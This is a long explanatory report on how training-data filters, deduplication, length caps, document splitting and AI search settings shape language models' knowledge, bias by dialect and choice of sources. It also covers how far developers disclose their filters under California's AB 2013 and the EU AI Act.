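*FairDeDup* (2024) compared models trained on LAION-400M, a large collection of captioned images, with models trained on a version from which similar images had been removed. Removing them consistently worsened gender bias when the models classified pictures or searched for them from a description. The effects on bias by age and by skin tone or race were mixed. The likely cause is a shift in who appears in the training images, though these results measure the models' behaviour rather than the images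 themselves.

The researchers then changed the selection rule to favour groups that a developer names in advance. The new rule gave fairer results than ordinary deduplication in every comparison for gender and for skin tone or race. Models trained with it still matched those trained on the full collection in standard tests. A developer could therefore save nearly as much computation without the extra bias, but would have to decide which groups to protect.

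### The crawler's limit on file size

The crawler imposes the first length limit. Common Crawl's *Content is truncated* explains that a cap is needed because some files, such as radio streams, are endless or exceptionally large. Common Crawl raised its cap from 1 MiB to the current 5 MiB in March 2025.

Allison (2022), in *Archiving enriched common crawl data?*, suggested a special crawl with a limit of 1 GB per file. Sebastian Nagel, a Common Crawl engineer, replied that a small cap lets the crawler choose pages without considering their size. If it takes 2,000 pages from one site, a 1 MiB cap limits the total to 2 GiB, but with a 1 GiB cap the total could reach 2 TiB, at a time when an entire monthly crawl took up less than 100 TiB. Nagel also asked whether anyone had measured how useful the cut-off files were.

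When the cap rose, the share of PDFs cut off fell from 25.7% to 6.8%, and the share of ordinary web pages cut off fell from 2.2% to 0.04%, according to Nagel and Vaughan (2025), in *March 2025 Crawl Archive Now Available*. These are shares of files, but Foppiano (2026), in *Counting Documents Is Not Counting Text*, counted words in a collection of 7.9 million PDFs from a 2021 crawl. The 1 MiB cap had cut off 23% of those files, which held 63% of the text. A 5 MiB cap would still cut off 6% of the files and 30% of the text.

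Cutting off the end of a PDF usually loses far more than its last pages, because a program may need information from the end of the file to open it. One common tool recovered 11.4% of the text in the cut-off files and another recovered 1.4%. Storing all these PDFs whole would have taken another 7.7 TiB, a small amount next to the 455 TiB of the March 2025 crawl. Foppiano recommends a separate policy for large PDFs instead of a higher cap for all files.

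Long reports lose the most text under the 5 MiB limit, since PDFs of more than 50 pages made up 5% of the collection but held 54% of its text. Scans are also at risk because images take up much more space than text. If an archive scans a typed oral history at 100 KB a page, the file exceeds the limit after about 52 pages, while a text-only version would fit easily. Older court rulings that exist only as scans have the same problem.

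Hugging Face's *FinePDFs* (2025) describes an attempt to recover such files by downloading them again from their original addresses. The team obtained 137 million usable PDFs from 303 million addresses (45%). Many older links were dead. The finished dataset has about 3 trillion tokens. Its largest English sources include government, legal and scientific sites, and one site with hundreds of thousands of horse-racing records.

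Small models trained on these PDFs and web text together scored higher on tests than models trained on the best web corpus the team tried. Files from the second download made up only about a tenth of the initial pool, and the team did not test them separately, so the experiment measured the value of PDFs in general. The cap probably reduces what models know, but nobody has measured by how much.

### Minimum and maximum lengths

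The 50-word minimum in the MassiveText rules removes short poems and death notices as well as captions. The 100,000-word maximum is about 330 printed pages at 300 words a page, so it can exclude a public inquiry's report, a trial transcript or a book of oral history interviews. The same interviews would pass if the archive put each one on its own web page.

As with file size, a maximum length can remove a much larger share of the text than of the documents. In *RefinedGAW* (2026), a corpus from German academic websites, 3% of the PDFs have more than 100 pages, but they hold 41% of the PDF tokens. A developer who set a 100-page limit could accurately report keeping 97% of the PDFs, but would keep only 59% of their tokens.

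Long documents do cause more extraction problems. The corpus's automatic checks found no problem in 80% of the PDFs, but those held only 39% of the text, while files flagged for severe repetition held 48%. Nobody checked the flags by hand, and a correctly extracted report might be flagged because it prints the same table headings on every page. The developers kept the flagged files so that users could decide whether to use them. Neither this corpus nor FineWeb comes with an experiment on what models lose through length limits, so any effect on knowledge is again an inference.

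### Judging a document by its first 512 tokens

FineWeb-Edu's classifier scores a whole document from at most 512 tokens of its text, or roughly 380 English words. That covers most of a short blog post but less than 4% of a 10,000-word interview.

The window is most likely to disadvantage documents that begin with formalities. A court ruling may open with the names of the parties and their lawyers, a report with acknowledgements and a table of contents, and an oral history with the date, the place and small talk. An encyclopedia article states its subject at once, and the classifier already favours that style. The window can also let in a long page of junk that has a good introduction.

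For the educational version of FinePDFs, Hugging Face trained a classifier to score the first 2,048 tokens of each document. If a document has more than 10,000 characters, the classifier also scores the last 2,048 tokens, and the document gets the higher score. This helps a report whose conclusions are clearer than its opening, but not an interview whose best part is in the middle. It also gives long documents two chances to pass. If each end had an independent 10% chance, a long document would pass 19% of the time. The real advantage is probably smaller, because the two ends of a document tend to be alike.

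Hugging Face did not publish a comparison with a classifier that reads only the opening, and Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz did not test how the window affects long pages. The claim that the classifier disadvantages rulings and oral histories is therefore inferred from how it works, not from a measured loss of pages or knowledge.

### Splitting documents during training

A document that passes every filter may still reach the model in pieces. Developers commonly join documents end to end and cut the result into blocks of equal length. FineWeb's test models used blocks of 2,048 tokens, so a 10,000-word interview of about 13,000 tokens would cover at least seven. When the model trains on the fifth block, it has no access to the first, where the speaker gave her name. Similarly, the later blocks of a long court ruling would lack the definition of "the appellant" given on its first page.

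*Fewer Truncations Improve Language Modeling* (2024) found that models trained on split documents were worse at following the text they were given and more likely to make statements that it did not support. The paper proposed Best-fit Packing, which fits whole documents together in each block of training text. This method wastes no more space than the usual one, works for billions of documents, and improved results on a broad range of tasks in both ordinary text and computer code.

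The method can keep a document whole only if it fits in one block, so a long interview or report still has to be cut or given a larger block. The experiments measured how well models use text they are given, so it remains an inference that splitting an interview also makes a model remember less about the people in it.

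## Observations of deployed systems: knowledge, dialect and choice of sources

A chatbot's answers reflect the combined effects of filtering, later training and, often, a web search. If filters matter in practice, finished models should do worse on places and dialects whose text was filtered out. Researchers have found such gaps in models from 2025 and 2026, but tracing a gap to a filter is much harder than finding it.

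### Knowledge of different countries

*ListQA* (2026) asks models for lists of facts drawn from Wikipedia. Models of every family and size tested did best on questions about the Americas and Europe and worst on questions about Africa and Asia. The paper suggests that training corpora contain too little about Africa and Asia, but this is an inference from the scores.

South America does not fit that explanation well. *Building High-Quality Datasets for Portuguese LLMs* (2025) cites an audit of text, speech and video collections in which, on average, less than 0.2% of the data came from South America. Yet South America was one of the regions with the best results in *ListQA*. People elsewhere also write about South America, so a filter could remove many of the continent's own websites and still leave most of the well-known facts about it.

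Other tests give different rankings. In *When Trivia Is Not Trivial* (2026), the model Velvet-14B correctly answered 66% of 341 questions about Africa, 63% of 690 about Asia and 59% of 4,288 about Europe. Quiz writers may ask harder questions about Europe, such as ones on minor kings, than about Africa, such as ones on capitals, so the scores may reflect the difficulty of the questions as well as the model's knowledge.

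Models' knowledge of local vocabulary also varies between countries that share a language. *Evaluating Geographic Lexical Knowledge in Large Language Models Across 21 Spanish-Speaking Countries* (2026) asked ten models yes-or-no questions about local expressions, and eight got their best score for Spain. On average, the models did worst on Equatorial Guinea and Chile. Chile has far more people and websites than Equatorial Guinea, so the amount of text online can't be the whole explanation.

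Some of these scores reflect a model's habits more than its knowledge. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored zero for 15 countries because it hardly ever answered yes. Ministral 3 8B had similar scores for all countries, between 0.59 and 0.70, but it answered yes to almost everything. If half the expressions are genuine, a model that always answers yes has a precision of 0.5, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.67.

*Do LLMs Rewrite History?* (2026) collected 55 answers about each historical event from five models. It classed 38% of the answers about 50 events in Guinea as non-factual, compared with 16% for 50 events in Japan. Iran had the highest rate, 53%, but the test included only one Iranian event. The models made few errors when asked to check facts and more when asked to write debate arguments or social media posts. Some of the false answers therefore probably reflect a tendency to comply with requests,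 which later training affects more directly than web filters do.

### From document counts to answers

To connect a knowledge gap to a corpus, researchers need a model whose training text they can search. Li, Goel and colleagues (2024), in *Attributing Culture-Conditioned Generations to Pretraining Corpora*, used OLMo-7B, an early Allen Institute model trained on Dolma. They had it complete sentences such as "My neighbor is Japanese. At dinner, my neighbor probably likes to eat", 300 times for each of 110 cultures, and did the same for clothing. For every dish or garment in the answers, they calculated

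contribution score = documents that connect the item with the culture ÷ all documents that mention the item.

A document usually counted as linking an item to a culture if it mentioned that culture at least as often as all other cultures combined. If an item's score for one culture was at least 2.6 standard deviations above its average, the researchers concluded that the model had memorised the link. By this test, 46% of the foods and 26% of the clothes came from memorised links.

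The model had memorised more items for cultures that the Dolma corpus mentions often, and none for some that are rarely mentioned. For the cultures with none, it tended to give generic answers such as "chicken" and "t-shirt", or items from better-known cultures. This is good evidence that thin coverage in a corpus leads to stereotyped or empty answers. But the researchers counted only documents that had survived filtering, so we can't tell whether a filter removed the missing documents or nobody had put them online.

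More documents do not always help. *On The Origin of Cultural Biases in Language Models* (2025) found that models working in Arabic struggled even with Arab names, foods and places that appear very often in the training text. The paper links a similar problem in English to names that have other meanings, and loosening a filter would not fix that problem.

### State media and political answers

Research on state media comes closest to tracing text from a corpus into the answers of commercial models. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) searched the Chinese part of CulturaX, an open corpus built from Common Crawl, for long passages from about 730,000 Chinese news articles that the state had scripted or selected. About 3.1 million documents matched, or 1.64%, 41 times the number from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that named political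 leaders or institutions, the share ranged from 3% to 24%.

Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites. Other websites had copied the text, so a developer who blocked the known government and news sites would miss most of it.

The researchers then tested whether such text changes a model's answers. They continued training copies of Llama 2, a 13-billion-parameter model from Meta, on scripted articles, on other state-controlled news with the same topics and dates, or on ordinary Chinese web pages. After 6,400 scripted articles, the model's answers in Chinese were more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's in almost 80% of comparisons. The other two kinds of text had a weaker effect in the same direction. Scripted text can therefore shift a model's answers, though commercial developers mix it with much more text of other kinds.

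Outsiders can't search the training data of commercial models, but they can compare answers in different languages. Research assistants compared GPT-3.5's Chinese and English answers to the same questions about China, without knowing which was which. They judged the Chinese answer more favourable to the government 75% of the time, compared with about 50% for questions on other subjects.

GPT-3.5 is now very old, so Solomon Messing, one of the researchers, led a repeat of the main tests on current models. He reports that every model still gave more pro-government answers about China in Chinese than in English. The models also completed distinctive phrases from Chinese state media much more often than the older models did, which suggests that their training data contains those phrases. Across 38 countries that are each home to more than 70% of their language's speakers, answers tended to be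 more pro-government in that language than in English by a wider margin where the press was less free (a correlation of −0.89 with press freedom). DeepSeek V4 Pro strongly favoured China in both languages, so comparing languages can miss a slant that affects both.

A filter could make this problem worse by removing the alternatives. Li, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, extracted 118 million articles by state-owned or state-funded media from FineWeb and FineWeb2. Among the English articles, government-controlled outlets supplied 39% in 2013 and 93% in 2025. The rest came from editorially independent broadcasters such as the BBC.

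State media as a whole fell from 0.36% of English pages to 0.19% over the same period. Multiplying the figures gives each group's share of all English pages:

| Outlets | 2013 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled | 0.14% | 0.18% |
| Independent | 0.22% | 0.01% |

Controlled outlets hardly increased their presence, while independent ones almost disappeared. Li, Haider and colleagues attribute the sharp change after mid-2024 to publishers blocking crawlers, which independent outlets did far more often. They applied 2025 labels to every year, which count the US agency behind Voice of America as controlled. The trend does not depend on this choice of labels, because the controlled share also rises with 2022 labels, from 33% to 82%.

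The effect could be larger in languages with little text online. State media supplied 17.8% of Uyghur pages and 7.8% of Belarusian pages in FineWeb2. In both languages, controlled outlets provided nearly 60% of those pages.

At least one developer has publicly explained its decision to filter state media, so readers can dispute it. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes extra filtering of Russian-language text to reduce propaganda. Its developers argue that Russian law suppresses opposing views, so Russian-language web pages on some subjects are disproportionately likely to give only the official view. If Russian state text spreads as Chinese state text does, a list of banned outlets would catch only part of it.

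### Dialect in finished models

Researchers can isolate the effect of dialect by giving a model the same content in two varieties of English. In 2024, Hofmann and colleagues reported in *Nature* that language models made covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect. *The Dialect Tax* (Yang, 2026) cites this work as evidence that a model can show covert prejudice without overt prejudice, and tests newer models for differences in performance.

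Yang gave models about 300 reasoning questions in each of four areas (mathematics, algorithms, logic and planning), once in standard American English and once in African American Language (AAL). OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families all did worse on the AAL versions. In tests on nine smaller open models, AAL lowered accuracy by 3.1 percentage points, while adding typing errors or translating the questions lowered it by at most 1.2 points. For one model in one area, 3 points is about nine answers, so the consistency across models is more convincing than any single result.

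Yang then looked for where the gap arises. One possible cause was the tokeniser, the program that divides text into tokens, because it splits AAL into slightly more tokens. When Yang made the models read one character at a time, the gap grew in five models and shrank in four, so word splitting does not seem to be the main cause.

Another test used models that had only been pretrained. Their average prediction error (loss) per token was 0.56 higher on AAL, so their perplexity was about 1.75 times as high. At least part of the gap therefore arises in pretraining, which fits the scarcity of AAL in filtered corpora. But Yang trained no models, so these tests can't separate the effect of filters from the effect of AAL being scarce on the web.

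Models also tend to replace the dialect with standard English. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) gave six open models text in AAL, and all six rated a standard English continuation as more likely than one in AAL. Grammar triggered this preference more strongly than other features. Many users may want answers in standard English, but if the bus driver with the choir blog asked for help with his dialogue, a model with a similar preference might rewrite the neighbours' speech in standard English.

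Reward models are a possible alternative explanation for dialect gaps. Developers train these models to score answers, then train the chatbot to produce answers that score highly. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) compared reward models' scores on African American Language (AAL) and White Mainstream English (WME). The reward models were 4% less accurate on average at predicting human preferences for AAL texts, and frequently gave those texts lower scores. They also steered conversations towards WME, even when the user had written in AAL. A chatbot could therefore avoid AAL even if its developer restored every AAL page that a web filter had removed.

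Yang's results on ten reward models are less consistent. Eight showed a significant preference, but its direction depended on the task. On average, they favoured standard English in questions about algorithms and AAL in questions about planning, and all the effects were small. Yang changed only the dialect of the question, so the test would not detect a penalty for answers written in AAL.

Reward models and web filters could both contribute, but reward models can't explain why perplexity is already higher before later training begins. Developers also usually build reward models from pretrained language models, which may pass on weaknesses from their corpora.

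### Lists of permitted sites

AI search tools also save money by limiting what the model reads, but they do so when someone asks a question. OpenAI and Anthropic let companies that build on their models restrict a search to listed sites or exclude listed sites. These settings don't show which lists, if any, OpenAI and Anthropic use in their own chatbots.

According to OpenAI's *Web search* documentation, developers can limit searches to a list of up to 100 sites. Its example, a question about a diabetes drug, permits five: two medical databases, the World Health Organization and two US health agencies. The US government runs four of the five. If a developer copied that list into an app for Kenyan patients, the app could not consult the Kenyan health ministry's site. OpenAI applies no list unless the developer supplies one, so this would be the developer's choice, but the developer could easily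 make it without considering what the list excludes.

Blocklists may also fail. In the OpenAI forum post *Web_search filters.blocked_domains appears to be ignored in some cases*, one developer reported that blocked sites still appeared among the sources in 13 of 213 tests.

The choice of sources can change an answer considerably. Li, Haider and colleagues asked GPT-4o and three other older models which country each of 251 disputed territories belongs to. Searching Wikipedia made the answers more accurate in seven of eight settings, while searching state media made them less accurate in eight of 16. The researchers judged accuracy against Wikipedia, which favored the Wikipedia searches. Models also answered more consistently across languages when they could search media from all the countries in a dispute rather than just one.

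### Pages shortened before the model reads them

Developers pay for every token that a model reads, so search tools shorten their results. OpenAI limits how much text its tool returns and warns that removing the limit can increase cost and delay. According to Anthropic's *Web search tool* documentation, newer Claude models can write code that filters search results before reading them, which reduces token use. Because Claude writes this code during the search, nobody can review in advance how it decides what is relevant.

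Anthropic's *Web fetch tool* documentation describes a simpler limit for single pages, which cuts off text beyond a chosen number of tokens. Anthropic estimates that an average web page has 2,500 tokens and a research paper 125,000. The limit in its sample code, 100,000 tokens, would leave almost any web page whole but remove the last fifth of such a paper. Like Common Crawl's crawler, the tool can't read text that a page loads with JavaScript, so the same site can be missing from both the corpus and the search.

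A low limit on fetched text can remove a page's main content. Agent Ecosystem Testing, an independent project, fetched a page of technical documentation with 25,925 characters, of which 81% were menus and similar clutter. The first heading came after 21,009 characters. The project's *Key Findings for Claude’s Web Fetch Tool, Claude-interpreted* reports that, with a limit of 5,000 tokens, Claude received only menu text from a tutorial. A plain-text version of the documentation page had 6,024 characters, so a site that offers such a version is much less likely to lose its content.

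*Answer Bubbles* (2026) found that answers from ChatGPT's search, Google's AI Overviews and Perplexity drew too heavily on long sources and too little on short ones, although we might expect shortening to favour short pages. The answers also over-represented Wikipedia and under-represented government sources. The study compared answers with the sources they cited, so it would not show which pages a tool had discarded earlier.

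### Which news sources assistants cite

In *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems*, Kai-Cheng Yang (2025) analysed 366,000 citations by search tools from OpenAI, Google and Perplexity. About 9% were to news sources, and most of those went to a small number of outlets. The quality and political leaning of the news sources did not significantly affect users' satisfaction, so a company that relied on user ratings might not notice a narrow or poor selection of sources.

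AI tools also cite obscure sites. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) examined answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity on politics, health and the environment. A few sites dominated, but most of the others appeared only once or twice. About 16% of all cited sources seemed to be AI-generated, so favouring a few sites did not guarantee that the tools chose the rest carefully.

Business arrangements also affect which sources AI tools cite. IPPR's *Revealed* (2026), an analysis by a British think tank, put 100 news queries to four tools. ChatGPT cited the Guardian in 58% of its answers and the BBC in none. The Guardian has licensing agreements with AI companies, while the BBC has tried to block them. OpenAI told City AM that it respects the choice of publishers like BBC News not to appear in ChatGPT's answers. The BBC's absence therefore results from its own decision and OpenAI's compliance,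 not from a cost-saving filter.

The evidence that licensing raised the Guardian's share is weaker. The Guardian was also the top source in Google's Gemini, at 53%, which a deal with OpenAI can't explain. With 100 queries, chance alone could shift such figures by about 10 points. Access can differ even within one company. Gemini never cited the BBC, but Google's AI Overviews cited it for 52.5% of the queries that produced an overview. A publisher's block doesn't always work, either. Tobitt (2026) notes in *AI answers cite ‘narrow range’ of top newsbrands* that Perplexity cited the BBC widely although the BBC blocks AI crawlers.

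### Moderation classifiers

Chatbot companies can also use small classifiers to check messages for abuse, because they cost less to run than a large model. If such a classifier mistakes dialect for abuse, it can block people before the main model answers. This is a reasonable concern because Sap and colleagues found bias against African American Language (AAL) in 2019, but they tested research classifiers on tweets, not the systems that protect today's chatbots.

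Small error rates would add up for regular users. If a classifier wrongly flags 1% of harmless messages in White Mainstream English (WME) and 2% in African American Language (AAL), someone who sends 50 harmless messages has a 39% chance of at least one false alarm in WME and 64% in AAL, assuming the errors are independent. A company could measure its own rates by running matched pairs of harmless messages through the classifier, as researchers already do with reward models.

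### Linking a gap to a filter

The effects of search settings are the easiest to trace. A developer can ask the same questions with and without a list of permitted sites, or with a higher limit on page length, and compare the answers. Gaps that arise in pretraining are harder to explain, because later training and search can hide them or add to them.

Suppose a model is 10 points less accurate on one region than on the others after pretraining, 7 points after later training and 4 points when it can search. Someone who tested only the finished product would see less than half the original gap. To find how much of the gap came from the filter, the developer would have to train a second model on unfiltered text. If that model had a gap of 8 points after pretraining, the filter would account for 2 of the 10 points.

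The evidence for the main gaps falls well short of this comparison.

| Observed gap | Link to training text | Link to a filter |
|---|---|---|
| Generic answers about some cultures | Document counts in OLMo-7B's corpus | None, because nobody counted the removed documents |
| More favourable answers about China in Chinese | Matching text in an open corpus, and an experiment with extra training | None for commercial models |
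| Weaker reasoning in AAL | Higher perplexity after pretraining | Indirect: FineWeb-Edu's filter raised perplexity on AAL tweets in a separate experiment |

Researchers could fill in the last column if developers gave them the raw pages, a log of which filter removed each one, and copies of the model from before and after later training. They would also need a good way to search the corpus. A search for a person's exact name misses sentences that refer to that person in other words, so *LMEnt* (2025) provides a corpus labeled to show where each person, place or thing is mentioned.

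To study AI search, researchers would need the text the model received. OpenAI's tool can list every web address the model consulted, but the list doesn't show which passages were kept when the text was shortened. Anthropic returns the content of search results in encrypted form.

Open models make some of this work possible now, but they can be much weaker than the products people use. In *When Trivia Is Not Trivial*, the open model Olmo 3.1 answered between 35% and 46% of questions correctly, depending on the historical period, while Google's Gemma 3, a slightly smaller model with unpublished training data, answered 62% to 78%. Smith and colleagues found that larger models can partly compensate for a topic's rarity, so a knowledge gap that researchers trace to a filter in Olmo may be smaller in a leading commercial model.

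## What companies disclose about their filters

Outsiders can't inspect the training data behind ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, so most of what they know about the filters comes from the companies. The companies used to disclose very little. In the survey of 55 technical reports, the developers of Claude and GPT-4 were among those that didn't describe removing harmful text. California and the European Union now require developers to publish summaries of their training data. To judge a filter, an outsider would need at least its name, its threshold, the reason for it and a measurement of what it removes.

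### California's Training Data Transparency Act

California's AB 2013 law took effect on 1 January 2026. Developers who offer generative AI to Californians must publish a "high-level summary" of their training data under twelve headings, including its sources and whether it contains personal information. The ninth heading covers filters and requires developers to state whether there was "any cleaning, processing, or other modification" and what it was for, according to the text in the Emerging Technology Observatory's *California AB 2013 (AI Training Data)*.

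Every developer of a large language model cleans its data, so the public learns almost nothing when a developer confirms that it did. The stated purpose of the cleaning could be more informative, but a developer could write only "to improve our models". An earlier version of the bill, summarised in an analysis by the California State Assembly, would have required "a description" of the cleaning. The final law dropped that wording, and neither version mentions thresholds or the kinds of writing that a filter removes.

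The law also lets developers decide how much detail is enough, PYMNTS notes, and sets no specific penalty for those who publish nothing, according to Mondaq's *California's AI Training Data Transparency Law Takes Effect*.

### The EU's template

Article 53(1)(d) of the EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models, including those behind chatbots, to publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of the content used to train them. The duty has applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and developers of older models have until 2 August 2027. All must use the form in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025). The Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce the duty since 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

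One of the Commission's aims is to help companies that build on a model assess how diverse its data is, so that they can guard against discrimination and protect linguistic and cultural diversity. A filter's effects on different writers would be useful for that. But the Commission also chose to protect "the precise manner in which providers curate the data" as commercially sensitive, and the form deals with filters in only a few places:

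- A developer must name any public dataset that supplies more than 3% of its public data of one type, such as text. If it used only part of that dataset, it must give its "general approach" to selecting the part.
- It must describe how it keeps out illegal content, for example with keyword lists or classifiers. The instructions exclude "data selection practices", such as those meant to make a model more capable, so quality classifiers fall outside this question.
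- It may add other information about data processing in an optional box.

Developers also report the size of their data on the form only after filtering, in one of three very broad ranges. Readers therefore can't calculate what share was removed. A developer that cut 200 trillion tokens of text to 11 trillion would tick the same box as one that cut 12 trillion to 11 trillion.

Developers must name the AI models that wrote any synthetic training text, but this part of the form doesn't cover models used to clean data. A team that used Llama to rate web pages, as the FineWeb-Edu team did, wouldn't have to mention it there. The form's compulsory parts also leave out text that a finished model looks up while answering, so they don't cover lists of permitted sites or limits on page length in AI search.

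The most revealing item is a list of domain names. Developers that run their own crawlers must list the top 10% by amount of content scraped, while small companies can list fewer. A researcher could use the list to find whole sites missing from it. It would be less useful for studying quality filters, because it ranks sites by how much the crawler scraped, not how much the filters kept. It also leaves out pages obtained through Common Crawl and would group all blogs hosted on wordpress.com under one entry.

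### What the companies filed

OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* is less than a page long. Apart from a remark about reducing personal information, its only description of data processing is one sentence that mentions "a variety of techniques" for improving performance and accuracy.

OpenAI's EU filing, *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), lists quality filtering, deduplication and safety filtering. It also states that OpenAI consults a US government list of notorious piracy markets when deciding which sites to exclude. Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026), which covers the Gemini 3 Pro family, lists the same three kinds of filter. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), for Claude Opus 5, mentions filtering and scoring only as ways to remove illegal content.

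QuillBot, which makes a writing assistant, filed its California summary as questions and answers. Under *What sort of training data processing is done*, the company says it typically filters text by automatic measures of grammaticality, fluency and clarity so that its models will write better.

| Filing | Filter named | Threshold | Reason | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, California | None | None | Performance and accuracy | None |
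| OpenAI, EU | Quality, deduplication, safety, piracy list | None | Quality, safety and copyright, in general terms | None |
| Google, EU | Quality, deduplication, safety | None | Lower risk and more reliable data | None |
| Anthropic, EU | Filtering and scoring for illegal content | None | Removing illegal content | None |
| QuillBot, California | Grammaticality, fluency, clarity | None | Better writing from its models | None |

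QuillBot's two sentences are the most useful to an outsider because they state what the filter selects for. Software that measures grammaticality may count the grammar of African American Language as a mistake, so a researcher would know to test for that. The term "quality filtering" alone could mean a preference like FineWeb-Edu's, one like DCLM's, or something else.

The bus driver with the choir blog would learn from the filings that OpenAI and Anthropic both used text from Common Crawl, so his post could have reached them. He couldn't tell from any of the filings whether a filter had then removed it because of his dialect, his short lines of dialogue or his one swear word.

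The template's question about selecting part of a dataset was the one most likely to get companies to describe their filters. OpenAI and Anthropic name Common Crawl without explaining how they chose pages from it, and Google names no dataset at all. OpenAI mentions deduplication only for its other public datasets, though it probably removed duplicates from Common Crawl too. Even if a company took the question to be about which crawls it used, and not about filters, its answer would help, because older crawls cut off many more long files.

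A single filing can also cover several models. Google's covers at least eight, from Gemini 3 Pro to Gemini 3.5 Flash, and OpenAI's also covers later releases of GPT-6 Astra. If either company changed a filter threshold between versions, its filing might not show the change.

In *Why is Anthropic's training data disclosure AI-generated?*, Johnston writes that Anthropic's California filing is the longest from the big developers but still too vague to meet the law's requirements. For example, it refers to "billions of tokens" of data, which he considers far too low. Anthropic's EU summary supports him, since it gives more than 10 trillion tokens of text for Claude Opus 5. Johnston also faults the law for not requiring developers to disclose the specific steps they take to filter their data.

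### How outside assessors rate the disclosures

*Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) found only five EU summaries of training content in a search up to 12 January 2026, none from a major developer. The first version of Google's summary is dated July 2026, about eight months after Gemini 3 Pro went on sale in the EU, although the Commission expects a summary by launch day. By early December, *GPAI Training Transparency*, a tracker run by the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin, had found 80 summaries and listed 46 models that seemed to need one but had none.

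The AI Accountability Lab grades each summary from A+ to F for transparency and for usefulness. GPT-6 Astra received C+ and D+, Gemini 3 Pro C+ and C, and Claude Opus 5 C and D+. The list of websites is a common weakness. When enforcement began, no developer had named the specific sites it crawled, according to the lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026). OpenAI's September filing for GPT-6 Astra again gives only categories, such as "legal and government resources".

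These grades are a poor guide to what a company has revealed about its filters. Only 17 of the 242 checks that Blankvoort and colleagues devised concern data processing, and they follow the Commission's template, which excludes quality selection. A company can do well on these checks by describing how it handles opt-outs and illegal content, without explaining how it chooses the rest of its text. OpenAI's summary for GPT-5.5 scored 90 out of 100 for transparency on data processing, according to the AI Accountability Lab, against about 68 overall.

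Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index rates developers on what they publish about their models, so it doesn't depend on either law. *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide* (Orr, 2026) reports that the index's December 2025 edition found training data still among the most opaque subjects, especially its acquisition and characteristics. When the index's researchers looked for the sources of Claude 4's data, they found that Anthropic's privacy documentation describes its crawler's behaviour but doesn't identify the specific sources for that model (Stanford CRFM, *Anthropic Transparency Report*).

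The AI Office may get fuller answers than the public does. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. It can order a company to correct a summary, but a correctly completed summary does not have to include a quality threshold.

### Why a list of contents is not enough

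Orr argues that even a more detailed list of a dataset's contents would not tell people why the developer included them or how to challenge that choice. Developers build datasets by trial and error, then describe the process as a tidy series of steps, which hides the points where they could have decided differently. For example, Orr notes that nobody outside the companies knows how the companies' own crawlers find new pages or which pages they visit first.

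Anyone can read C4's list of banned words, but readers can't tell from the list alone why Google chose to exclude a whole page for containing just one of them. A critic who knew the reason could propose another way to achieve the same aim, such as the German model's limit on the share of profane words.

But Orr underestimates what researchers can learn from a dataset's contents alone. Without needing Google's reasons, Dodge and colleagues compared pages from before and after filtering and found that C4's blocklist removed pages labelled as African American Language far more often than others. Stated reasons can also mislead, and outsiders can rarely check them the way they can check a measured effect against the data.

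### The case for secrecy

Developers treat the way they select and process data as core intellectual capital, according to an analysis by the law firm Goodwin that PYMNTS describes. xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, told a court that its datasets are "valuable precisely because they are not public", according to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). In a later motion, it wrote that California's training data disclosure law "hands competitors a roadmap", according to Law360's *XAI Seeks To Block Calif. GenAI Training Data Disclosure Law*.

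Good filters are worth money because they reduce the computation a model needs to reach the same result. Wettig and colleagues got most of FineWeb-Edu's average benefit just by copying its mix of topics and formats, so a company that published the mix its own filter produces could give away most of the benefit it had paid to develop.

The argument is weaker for other facts. Copying the topics alone brought a much smaller gain in the same experiment, so publishing topic shares would give away less. Knowing that a filter keeps 62 pages in one dialect for every 100 in another would help a rival very little, but it would matter a great deal to people who write in the first dialect. A company with good reason to keep its classifier secret could therefore still publish how the classifier treats different groups.

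Copyright lawsuits give companies another reason to say little. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over its training data, and the New York Times has sued OpenAI. In December 2025 an OpenAI representative urged California lawmakers not to make developers tell copyright holders whether their works are in the training data, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Urges California Lawmakers To Drop Copyright Transparency* (2025). Filter records carry a similar risk, because a log of the pages a filter removed is also a list of pages the company copied, which a copyright holder could use in court.

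Secrecy also makes filters harder to game. Anyone can download FineWeb-Edu's classifier, so a spammer or propagandist can score a page, rewrite it and score it again until it passes. The Wikipedia-style rewrites that Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz tested show that this can work without adding any information. A secret filter gives an attacker no such feedback, though it also keeps honest researchers from finding the weakness first. The risk of gaming is a strong reason not to publish the classifier or its exact threshold, but a spammer would gain little from knowing what share of a country's pages the filter removes.

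### xAI's challenge to the California law

xAI, now called SpaceXAI, sued California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, on 29 December 2025. It argues that the law takes its trade secrets in breach of the Fifth Amendment, which protects private property, and compels it to speak in breach of the First, which protects free speech. IAPP's *xAI v. Bonta* reports that the company also relies on the Fourteenth Amendment.

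xAI asked for a preliminary injunction, an order that would have stopped California from enforcing the law while the case continued. Judge Jesus Bernal refused on 5 March 2026 because the company had not shown that it was likely to win. Mondaq's *When Courts Become the Regulator* points out that he did not decide that the law is constitutional.

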